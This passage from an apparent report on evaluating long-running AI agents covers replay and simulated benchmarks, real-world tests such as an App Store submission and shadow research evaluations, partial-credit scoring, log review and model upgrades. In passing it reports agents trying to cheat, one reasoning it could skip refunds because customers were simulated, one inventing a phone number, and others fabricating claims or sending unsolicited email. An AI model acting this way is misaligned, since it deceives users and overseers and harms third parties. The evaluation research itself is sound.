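| Meet a broker's deadlines | 76.2 ± 12.0 | 49.4 ± 40.5 | 68.3 ± 6.9 |

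A perfect score is 100 in each row, but the rows use different measures. No method was best at everything. Agents on the schedule revised their forecasts most often and kept pushing them towards certainty, which made many of the forecasts badly wrong. Sleeping agents sometimes missed whole days of filings.

Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model or waking method. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 delivered a daily digest correctly for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

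Cost limited the study to cheaper models, so the scores do not show what the strongest agents could do. The simulated clock also stops while the model thinks. This hardly matters for an agent that acts a few times a day, but it would overstate a slow agent's performance on a task where seconds matter.

### One codebase through many changes

For software, a designer can replay a project's history, using the order of the work in place of the passage of time. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, first released as EvoClaw, that groups the changes between releases of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones and identifies which milestones depend on which others. The agent receives written requirements for a milestone and changes the code. Once it has finished everything a later milestone depends on, it receives that milestone too.

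Deng and Chen's *EvoClaw*, which introduces the benchmark, reports that some of these histories cover up to 750 days. Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 2.7 hours per project in one harness, and testing a leading model on the full benchmark cost about $500.

Scores fell when agents had to build on their own earlier code. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% on the continuous project. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but broke existing ones faster than they repaired them. A curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6's results levels off at about 45%, which would mean that more milestones would hardly raise its overall score. This is an extrapolation, and the model is several generations old.

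*EvoArena* (2026), by contrast, starts each step of its software tasks from the project's real history, regardless of what the agent did before. This is useful for testing whether an agent can keep up with a changing codebase, but the agent's mistakes don't carry over to later steps. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent would maintain a program for a year needs a continuous design, in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier work.

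### Artificial worlds that run in real time

SentinelBench, the monitoring test in which one agent slept and another watched the page, uses scripted events. The software plays the script in real time but compresses it to ten minutes by default, so a post might collect 100 likes in that time. A speed setting can stretch the script to any length.

Compressing long waits into short ones hides much of the cost of waiting inefficiently. With ten-minute tasks, Maldaner and colleagues found a median cost of $1.17 for the sleeping agent and $0.23 for the page-watching agent. Stretching the tasks to 40 minutes quadrupled the sleeping agent's cost but only doubled the page-watching agent's. If the sleeping agent's cost kept rising in proportion to the task's length, a week-long task would cost about $1,170. An agent that expected to wait a week would probably sleep for longer at a time, but an evaluator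 cannot check this with ten-minute tasks.

Other designers build an artificial world but run it in real time. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 real days. The agents in each town had more than 120 tools and could vote on its rules. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Although all five started in the same conditions, the outcomes ranged from stable government to the loss of the entire population. Because each set-up had only one town, we cannot tell how much of the variation came from the models and how much from chance.

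The towns received live news and New York weather, which made the world less predictable for the agents. It also meant the simulation could not run faster than real time, because future reports were not yet available. The towns had begun to diverge visibly in the first week, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that short observations might predict long-run outcomes. Testing this would require a new set of towns.

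### What a faster clock leaves out

Real people are the hardest part to simulate. The original Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula, and they could not talk to the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real office shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts and started a craze for metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. Designers can add difficult customers to a simulation after seeing such problems, as Andon Labs did with refunds, but real customers will keep causing new problems. Some customer reactions also take months, as when a shop slowly loses regular customers after a few bad deliveries.

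Because replay uses real events, it includes surprises the designer never thought of. But the recorded events don't change in response to the agent. If an agent buys a large number of a company's shares, the recorded price stays the same. Goel and colleagues therefore limit their method to predictions, where the agent's choices hardly affect events. The method would not suit a test of running a shop, because nobody recorded what customers would have done at other prices.

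Rare events are likely to be missing from a recording. An event that happens once a year on average has about a 22% chance of appearing in a 90-day recording, and replaying the recording a hundred times does not change that. The two-week broker task in ReLiveGym contains 29 trades that need protection but only two demands for extra funds, so the score mostly reflects the trades. A designer can insert more emergencies, but then the score no longer measures how often an agent would fail in normal use.

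Simulations can also leave out real costs. The original Vending-Bench score does not deduct the price of running the model. At a real shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco, model fees came to $15,744 by late June 2026, against revenue of $17,194.

Finally, an agent may behave differently if it realises it is in a simulation. Petersson quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The evaluator cannot tell from this whether the model would cheat a real customer. Better realism may help, but the agent could still recognise the simulation because a year passes in a few hours.

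### When a newer model has seen the recording

A replay only works if the model has not already been trained on what happens next. Developers train models on text collected up to a cutoff date, and a newer model's training data may cover the weeks in the recording.

The ReLiveGym recordings run from 1 March to 30 June 2026. Jin and colleagues chose a start date after the known training cutoffs of the models they tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, ends on 31 May. The model could then have seen 92 of the 122 recorded days. Six of the eight tasks would fall entirely within its training period, and a seventh would fall within it except for the last day. Only the last of the eighth task's three episodes extends into June. The recording would therefore have been out of date for this model within weeks of the paper's publication.

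Remembering even a few answers can distort the results. If a model with GPT-5.5's accuracy in FutureSim remembered the answers to a random 10% of the questions, its score would rise from 24.8% to about 32.3%. That is a bigger gain than GPT-5.5 made by answering each question separately on the day before it was settled.

The most reliable remedy is to record a fresh window. Jin and colleagues have released their software for this purpose, and Goel and colleagues plan to keep updating their questions and articles. The new window has to start after the model's cutoff and end before the test. In the example, GPT-6.2 Astra was released 169 days after its assumed cutoff. A 90-day window would fit in that time, but an evaluator who wanted six months of clean data would have to wait until the end of November. A full year of data would not be available until the following June, when a newer model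 would probably have replaced this one.

Scores from different windows are hard to compare because some months are harder to predict than others. For example, the three news episodes in ReLiveGym contain 25, 30 and 33 sudden price moves. The evaluator should therefore rerun older models on the new window, which is safe because their training data ends before the new model's. At $20 a run, repeating eight tasks with three waking methods and three runs each would cost $1,440 per model. An older model can't be rerun if its developer has withdrawn the snapshot.

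Another remedy is to alter the records, for example by changing names, dates and prices. The changes have to be consistent across every article and price series, or the agent may detect contradictions. A model whose training data included the real outcome may also rely on it instead of the altered news and score lower as a result. Because the changes create a new test, the evaluator also has to run the older models on it.

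Evaluators can also test for recall by asking the model the questions without giving it any news, and comparing its accuracy with its accuracy on similar questions about events after its cutoff. If it correctly answers 30% of 330 old questions and 18% of 330 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be chance and suggests that the model remembers some answers. A gap of three points could easily be chance, so the test can miss a small amount of memory. Dropping every question the model answers correctly without news would also remove those it guessed correctly, and would leave a different test for each model.

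Recordings of public software projects may already be in models' training data when they are first used as tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the project histories they use, and suggest using newer changes or private code. Memory of the training data probably helps most when a milestone starts from the original code, because the model may have seen that code. Some of the gap between separate and continuous work could therefore come from memory.

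A simulated business has no recorded outcome for a model to remember, so it should remain useful as a test for longer. But developers can train models on similar simulations, and the simulation itself can change if it relies on outside services. Goel and colleagues classify Vending-Bench 2 as not reproducible.

### Checking a simulation against a real run

The best way to check a simulation is to run the same agent in it and in the real setting. For a replay test, an evaluator could run an agent live for four weeks while recording everything it could see, then replay those weeks to fresh copies of the same agent. Because the model has not changed, it cannot have learned the outcome in between. The evaluator would decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then compare the scores, when the agents acted and the kinds of mistakes they made.

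Several runs are necessary because an agent's scores vary so much from run to run. In ReLiveGym, Qwen3.7-plus's scores for predicting price moves had a standard deviation of 4.4 points when it used the sleeping method. An evaluator would need about 13 live runs and 13 replays to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two. The live runs can happen at the same time because the agents only read the news and issue warnings.

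A simulated shop is harder to check, because copies of an agent cannot all run the same real shop. An evaluator could give the simulation the real shop's opening stock, prices and costs, run it many times, and see whether the real result falls within the simulated range. A single shop is enough to show that a simulation is badly wrong, but showing that it ranks agents correctly requires several shops and several agents.

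Some researchers have partly checked how well simulations match live conditions. Anthropic set up its office shop to see how its simulated research would carry over to the physical world, and found that the simulation lacked important things. But the shop had different goods, customers and tools, and Anthropic's report gives no score from a matching simulation. Goel and colleagues compared their agents' forecasts with those of people betting on Polymarket, a prediction market. GPT-5.5's forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister moved much as the market's did, though slightly later. This suggests that the replay contained much of the relevant news, but it compares an agent with people, not a simulated run with a live one.

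Andon Labs has started turning moments from its real businesses into repeatable tests. At one of its radio stations, a Gemini model played a marching song associated with the Nazi-era German army after a listener asked for it. The team replayed the request 25 times to each of four models. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song about half the time and Grok 4.3 over 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. This tests a single decision rather than months of work. None of these teams appears to have published a matched comparison of complete long runs, so it is still unclear whether the agent that earns most in a simulated shop would also earn most in a real one.

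## Running and scoring long evaluations in the real world

A simulated shop has only the customers and mishaps that its designer invented or recorded. To find out how an agent handles anything else, an evaluator has to give it a real job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. An agent attempts a long, messy task outside a closed benchmark, usually once or a few times, and people study in detail what it did. The researchers belong to CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 people from universities, government, non-profits and industry that plans to publish a new evaluation every one or two months.

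CRUX looks for five features: a real setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, people who can step in when the agent gets stuck, and conclusions that come mainly from reading the agent's logs. An evaluation doesn't need all five. For example, the group counts a project in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), even though the agent worked in a closed environment.

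The argument for real-world tests is that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A program can score a task only if the task is precisely defined, and developers can train models on any task defined that precisely, so benchmark scores may overstate what agents can do elsewhere. They may also understate it, for instance when an agent fails a task only because a website requires proof that the user is human. A person can step in when that happens in one long run, but not in hundreds of short ones.

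### Planning a test with very few runs

The evaluator begins by choosing a task and deciding what success would show. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a web browser that hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents wrote in a week at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The browser had over a million lines of code and could display simple websites, but it was far from ready for ordinary use. It was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a week on a well-defined job, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want. Opinions of the browser and of Carlini's compiler differed sharply, partly because neither project had specified which of these abilities it was measuring.

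The evaluator also needs written rules for human help, because help can affect whether an agent succeeds. The rules should list the kinds of help that do not count against the agent, such as approving a login, and require a record of when, why and how anyone stepped in. When Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer, both failed on their own and tried to cheat. One succeeded with human guidance.

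CRUX recommends dry runs before the real attempt to find faults in the harness and the scoring. During the attempt, evaluators should log every action and its cost. Ideally, they should also have a second agent watch for errors as they happen, because reviewers can miss them afterwards. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the conclusions and look for anything the evaluators overlooked.

The report should claim only what so few runs can support. A success shows that the agent can do the task with the help it received, but not how often it would succeed. CRUX also advises against using these tests to rank agents, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between agents.

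### A 45-minute job with a ten-day wait

For its first evaluation, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, had its own Mac, email address and developer account. The researchers told it that this was a test and that it would lose marks only for unnecessary requests for help. They thought it might otherwise avoid asking for help it needed.

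The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. Almost all of the run time was therefore spent waiting for Apple, and a faster model could not have shortened that wait.

The waiting also accounted for most of the cost. Of the roughly $1,000 spent on the whole attempt, only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. These checks cost $35 an hour at first. The agent then cut this to $3 an hour by using sub-agents and shorter memory files, though nobody had told it to save money. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400. Even at $3 an hour, a 13-week wait would cost about $6,600.

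People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's requirements or faults in the test set-up. CRUX counted only one intervention as unnecessary, when the agent could not find login details it already had. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which the researchers noticed only in a later review of the logs. The app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

This is good evidence that an agent could nearly automate publishing a simple app in early 2026, but weaker evidence about harder cases. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so we don't know how the agent would have handled a rejection.

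### Research questions with unpublished answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a second CRUX project, which tested much less well-defined work. The researchers gave an agent the central question from an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

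The researchers took questions from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether it is possible to measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits, and full web access. The original authors helped set these budgets and worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach.

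The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and unclear writing. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

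The logs show how the projects went wrong. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches to the detector, discarded them all within 14 hours, and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to build could not work. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

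More time might have helped, since the original authors had worked for months and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues doubt this, because the agents left much of their budgets unused and the reviewers objected to the agents' judgement, not to the number of experiments. The agents also had to submit a paper instead of just reporting that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative result. A software fault also made the harness reset the agent's session 14 times in the detector run and five times in the other.

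To check whether the harness had caused the problems, the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, by spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

Before the main runs, the team asked 12 collaborators to predict the results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen. Collecting such forecasts takes little effort and makes it harder to claim afterwards that everyone knew what an agent would do.

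Each run took only six days, but the paper is dated 10 August 2026, 74 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. By then the team was already planning runs with Claude Opus 5.

### Public experiments that last for months

Very few open-world evaluations have lasted as long as the work they are meant to inform. One of the best known is Anthropic's office shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for the first month. For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, added locations and let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to manipulate the agent. Kapoor and colleagues report that the shop lost nearly all its revenue through the agent's poor planning, false claims and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit every week, but the journalists still persuaded it to give everything away.

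The third phase is Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which has a three-year lease. An agent called Luna chooses the products and hires the staff. If new models keep appearing about every 73 days, roughly 15 will come out before the lease ends.

The shops are weak evidence of how quickly models are improving. The model, the locations and the customers changed between phases, so nobody can tell how much of the later profit came from a better model.

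AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, has a similar difficulty. Since April 2025, it has given groups of agents their own computers, a shared chat and goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event that people attend in person. In 2025 the agents often made things up, misjudged their own progress or repeated the same useless steps, though those of late 2025 did noticeably better. But the goals had changed as well as the models, and a group's result doesn't cleanly measure any single model in it.

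Long tests with live access can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Agents in AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In one of the shadow evaluations, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. An evaluator should decide in advance which accounts, funds and contacts an agent may use, require approval before it buys something or writes to strangers, and have someone available to stop it. CRUX told Apple about its app four weeks before publishing because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

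### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to an agent that nearly completes a three-month project and one that abandons it on the first day. An evaluator with only a few runs needs to capture that difference, and one way is to divide the project into milestones and give credit for each.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, did this for 46 computer tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a program that analyses climate data. If milestone k has weight wₖ and earns a score rₖ between 0 and 1, the score for the task is

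R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Some milestones are all or nothing, such as passing a set of tests. Others are scored on a scale, such as how closely a reproduced figure matches the original. In many tasks, most of the points come from hidden checks that use harder inputs than the examples the agent is shown, so it cannot score well by writing code that handles only those examples.

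The researchers ran 17 models once on each task, usually for up to 90 minutes, and counted a score of at least 0.95 as a pass. Only 50 of the 782 runs passed, and 241 scored below 0.05. The remaining 491 made some progress that a pass-or-fail score would have hidden, including 90 that scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Ten models did not complete any task perfectly, so the strict pass rate could not rank them, but partial credit could because their average scores differed.

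However, partial credit can also rank agents in the wrong order for a particular purpose. Suppose two agents each attempt five projects, and every project has five equally important milestones, the last of which is a finished product:

| Project | Milestones reached by agent A | Milestones reached by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average partial credit | 44% | 80% |
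| Projects finished | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Agent B has almost twice as much partial credit but has finished nothing. A company with engineers who can complete the last step might prefer B, while a customer who wants a working product should choose A. A would score higher than B only if the last milestone had more than 5.5 times the weight of each of the others. In Li and colleagues' results, pass rates and average scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order), so the choice of measure affects real rankings too. Evaluators should report both measures, and fix the milestones and weights before seeing any results.

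The timing of the checks also matters, because agents can undo their own work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) recommends checking repeatedly whether progress continues, stalls or disappears. In a 13-week project, the evaluator could save a checkpoint every week and score them all later. The weekly scores would distinguish an agent that reached 15 of 20 milestones by week eight but finished with only 11 from one that climbed slowly to 11.

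### Finding where a project went wrong

Milestones can also show whether a run tested the ability the evaluator cared about. Suppose a memory task requires the agent to find a piece of information early on and use it much later. In 20 runs, the agent finds the information eight times and then uses it correctly seven times. Its main weakness is finding information, since it succeeded in 88% of the runs in which it had something to remember. The overall success rate of 35%, taken alone, would wrongly suggest poor memory.

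In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting how often an agent finds the information it is supposed to reuse, alongside how often it succeeds afterwards. In their study of computer-security tasks, many of an older Gemini model's failures came before it had found that information, while a substantial share of a newer Gemini model's failures came after. A diagnosis of one model's failures may therefore not apply to its successor, even on the same test.

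Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, went further and measured three parts of an agent's working process. They had seven models attempt 36 technical tasks three times each, for a total of 756 runs with limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agents tried to improve things such as a machine-learning model or a slow program, and a program scored each version they tested. From these scores, the researchers calculated:

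- solution framing, which is higher if the agent finds a strong approach early;
- execution, which is higher if its changes usually run and give correct results;
- feedback control, which is higher if it keeps its best result and recovers from changes that make things worse.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final results (0.663 and 0.652) and the same score for framing. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889) but lower on feedback control (0.858 against 0.920). The difference in feedback control could matter in a longer project, where an agent has more chances to lose good work, but these runs lasted at most 12 hours, which is too short to confirm it.

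The researchers calculated these scores with fixed rules, not an AI judge. This works only if a program can score the work at every stage. An evaluator could score a shop in a similar way by its weekly profits, with more noise, but a half-written research paper has no equivalent measure.

Repeating each task also showed that an agent's best attempt can be misleading. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 when scores were averaged over three runs, but only 0.122 when each model's best run counted. Weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably. An evaluator who publishes only the best of several long runs will therefore make agents look more alike than customers would find them. Averaging over repeated runs is expensive, though. The study cost about $100,000 in model use, even though no task lasted more than half a day.

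### Expert review when there is no right answer

No program can decide whether a research paper, a business plan or a year of management was good, so the evaluator needs experts to judge the work, preferably without knowing whether a person or an agent did it.

Blind review has its own problems. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the one that gets in.

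Shadow evaluations avoid some of this because the graders know the question well. But the graders also know that an AI wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach. In this case, one member of the core team was also an author of the original detector paper. The team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, a view that poor results would support. The team has published the reviews, and both papers were poor enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, though it could decide the outcome for a borderline paper.

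An evaluator could combine the two approaches by having experts with no stake in the answer grade the agent's work alongside human work on the same question, all in the same format and without names. At least two experts should grade each piece before discussing it. They should also guess which pieces came from an agent. If most of them guess correctly, the review was not really blind.

Including good human work also tests the reviewers. During the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. Because both final papers were poor, it is unclear whether the reviewer recognised poor research or rejects everything.

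### Checking whether the work lasts

Some faults appear only when people begin to depend on the work. The port of Bun had passed its tests before users ran into its limit on file names. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, and announced that the new version covered 94% of the original's features and had cost $1,100. Later analyses found persistent security weaknesses in it.

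A delayed check looks for faults at set times after the agent finishes, for example at 30 and 90 days. For software, the evaluator could count new faults, the hours people spent on repairs and the share of the agent's code still in use. For a shop, the number of returning customers and unpaid bills would be more useful. Human work of the same age is a fair comparison, because it also develops faults.

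The disadvantage is that the result arrives later. If the best systems' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 90-day delay multiplies the ageing factor by about 1.8. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by publishing the first result immediately for people choosing an agent this month, then adding the delayed result for those who need it to decide how much maintenance to plan for.

### Reading 13 million tokens

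Logs this long are very hard to analyse. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run from the shadow evaluations, in which an agent worked on the detector question. The run produced about 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), 89% of them from sub-agents. The main agent launched sub-agents 79 times, received 57 messages from its human operator and went through eight compactions, in which the harness replaces a long history with a shorter summary. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read the whole log.

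Transect, a free software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helps people find the parts of a long run's log that are worth reading. It places the run on a timeline with one step for each output of the main agent. It takes some information directly from the log, such as when a compaction happened and how many tokens the agent used. For the rest, a language model labels what the agent was doing, using a list of activities the evaluator has defined in advance, such as "Debugging" or "Writing up". A reviewer can go from any label to the passage it describes.

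The timeline shows that the agent spent a long opening period mostly arranging permissions and tools, often with the operator's help. Self-review and writing the manuscript used roughly three quarters of the tokens, and sub-agents did almost all of that work. Thinking of possible solutions used about 22,000 tokens. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising". This fits Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion, from their own analysis of the logs, that the agents produced thorough negative results and few new ideas.

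The package also helped the researchers check the manuscript's 46 references. They searched three public databases and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with four of 69 in the human paper. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the source, but reviewers can use it to identify references that need a closer check.

Kirgis and colleagues report three interventions in their main experiment, far fewer than the 57 operator messages. They may have left out routine messages about permissions, or the figures may describe different runs. Pilditch and colleagues name the model as Claude Opus 4.7, while the original paper lists Opus 4.8 for its runs in OpenClaw. An evaluation report should define what counts as an intervention and identify each run.

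The activity labels also need checking. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for 474 of them (81.7%). The judge is fairly consistent, but it could still be making the same mistakes every time. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs contain a new hypothesis, and the judge labels all 20 as "Reflecting" in every round. If it labels the other 80 correctly, it has perfect agreement and 80% accuracy but misses every new hypothesis.

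The labelling rules could produce this kind of error because each output gets only one main label, so an idea that appears during debugging may not be counted. Using several models as judges would reveal some mistakes, but models with similar training may make the same ones.

To measure the judge's accuracy, human experts have to label some of the outputs without seeing its answers. A small sample may not be enough for rare activities. If experts checked 100 of the 578 outputs without a "Hypothesising" label and found no hypotheses, the judge could still have missed as many as 15 in the whole run. Reviewers should therefore also search where new ideas are most likely, such as just after a failed experiment.

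### How much a few runs can show

Even a perfect reading of the logs does not show how often an agent would succeed. Suppose it succeeds in two of three runs, so that its observed success rate is 67%. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate p at which at least two successes in three runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025

This gives p = 9.4%. The upper end is the rate at which two or fewer successes would be equally unlikely. There, 1 − p³ = 0.025, so p = 99.2%. The three runs have ruled out almost nothing. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

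| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 47% to 83% |

The two rejected research papers correspond to the second row. Two rejections alone don't rule out that agents like these might succeed most of the time. The details make this much less likely, because both papers scored near the bottom of the scale and a different model in a different harness repeated most of the mistakes. But this evidence covers only two research questions, and agents might do better at another kind of research.

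Comparing agents takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 80%, an evaluator needs about 82 independent runs of each agent. At $3,000 a run, the 164 runs would cost $492,000, excluding grading.

The intervals also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do later. Three attempts at one project satisfy this only if the evaluator wants to know how the agent performs on that project. To measure an agent's general ability, an evaluator with the resources for six long runs should usually use six different projects.

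## What to do when a new model arrives during the test

At the recent median of 73 days between releases, an evaluator who starts a 24-week test on a model's release day can expect two successors before the test ends. It is best to decide in advance how to respond, because by week ten the evaluator knows how the runs are going and may be tempted to abandon the disappointing ones.

### Keep, stop, switch or run both

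Running the old snapshot until the test ends gives a full-length result for one model in one harness, which is most useful to a company that will keep using the same agent.

A model's name does not always refer to the same weights. For example, Google Cloud offers Gemini aliases that automatically switch to the latest stable version. To keep a model fixed, the evaluator should request a dated snapshot where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request. René Zander, who runs ten scheduled agents for his own business and for clients, began recording which model answered because Claude Fable 5 can pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In *The Next Model Shipped Before My Last One Finished Probation*, he also describes testing each candidate model on 15 saved cases and running the old model beside it for its first three shifts.

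Stopping early saves money, and the unfinished runs still provide some evidence. Suppose ten runs have each lasted 11 weeks without a serious failure, for a total of 110 agent-weeks. If the risk is the same every week, the chance of completing 24 weeks without a serious failure is at least 52%, with 95% confidence. But these runs provide no evidence about problems that first appear later, such as in week 15. The calculation is valid if the evaluator stopped because of a release date, but not if they stopped because of how the runs were going.

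Many customers would move the running job to the new model. A test that does the same measures the agent as its operator maintains it over time, rather than any single model. If new models are released in weeks 8 and 16, the result after 24 weeks depends on three models and two handovers. If a shop's weekly profit rises from $300 to $420 after the first switch, the new model may be better at the job, but the increase could also come from suppliers the old model found or from the approach of Christmas.

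A company that buys an agent as a service and leaves upgrades to the supplier is paying for this mixture of old and new models. In that case, the evaluator should test the upgrade policy itself and write down how soon to switch, which checks come first and who approves the change. To find out whether upgrading helps, they can switch a random half of the runs to the new model and leave the rest on the old one. The difference in results between the halves is the effect of upgrading a job in progress, including any damage from the handover.

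Running the new model alongside the old one costs the most, but it gives a complete result for the old model and early evidence about the new one. If the project can be copied, the new model can start from the old one's work.

### The continuation test

A continuation test gives the same half-finished project to both models and compares what they do with it:

1. Choose the checkpoints before the run begins, either by date or by an event such as the first failed test.
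2. At each checkpoint, save everything the work depends on, including files, the agent's notes and history, software versions and the contents of any accounts. Score this saved state.
3. Give copies to the old and new models, with several runs and the same budget for each. The old model should restart from a copy too, so that both models face the same interruption.
4. If there is enough money, also have the new model do the project from the beginning.
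5. Compare the progress each model makes after the checkpoint.

This works for a software project or a simulated business, which the evaluator can copy exactly, but not for a real shop.

Scoring the saved state matters because the work may already pass the tests when the new model takes over. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had other agents take over. At 61 of those points, the code already passed the official tests, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Success in those cases is weak evidence that the successor could have finished the work itself.

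### Inherited mistakes and inherited progress

The largest study of one model continuing another's work is by researchers at Amazon Web Services. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran agents 58,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In half of the handovers a cheaper, weaker model began and a stronger one took over, which resembles an upgrade. The researchers varied what the stronger model received along with the edited files. The table shows the share of problems solved, counting only those the first model was still working on when the switch came:

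| What happened | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model worked alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model got the full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model got a summary by the weaker one | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Stronger model got only the edited files | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model worked alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

When each model worked alone, Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate was 18.5 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's. When Opus continued from Haiku's work and full history, its lead over Haiku was only 8.5 points. An evaluator who relied on the second test would have underestimated the difference by more than half.

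Continuing also cost more for this pair, averaging $1.61 per problem, compared with $0.90 for abandoning Haiku's work and starting again with Opus. The $0.90 includes the cost of the abandoned work. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting but solved fewer problems.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss in an ordinary upgrade. The gap between Haiku and Opus is wide, and a model's immediate predecessor should leave fewer mistakes behind. Ganz and colleagues also ran each set-up only once per problem. An evaluator can't correct for the loss with a fixed percentage, because the loss depends on the task. When the GPT pair searched the web for hard-to-find facts, the stronger model recovered 96% of the gap after taking over. In tasks where the user revealed the requirements gradually, the stronger Claude model recovered 86%, partly because nobody could have finished the task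 before the last requirement arrived. A months-long project whose goals change may be more like this case than like fixing a bug.

The timing of the handover also matters. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) replayed the recorded commands of finished runs to restore the workspace at chosen points, then let a different model continue. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, Kimi K3 solved 73.5% alone. It solved 62.0% when it replaced the weaker Qwen3.8-27B at 30% of the way through a run, and 50.4% when it did so at 75%. Kimi had more of Qwen's mistakes to find and undo at later checkpoints.

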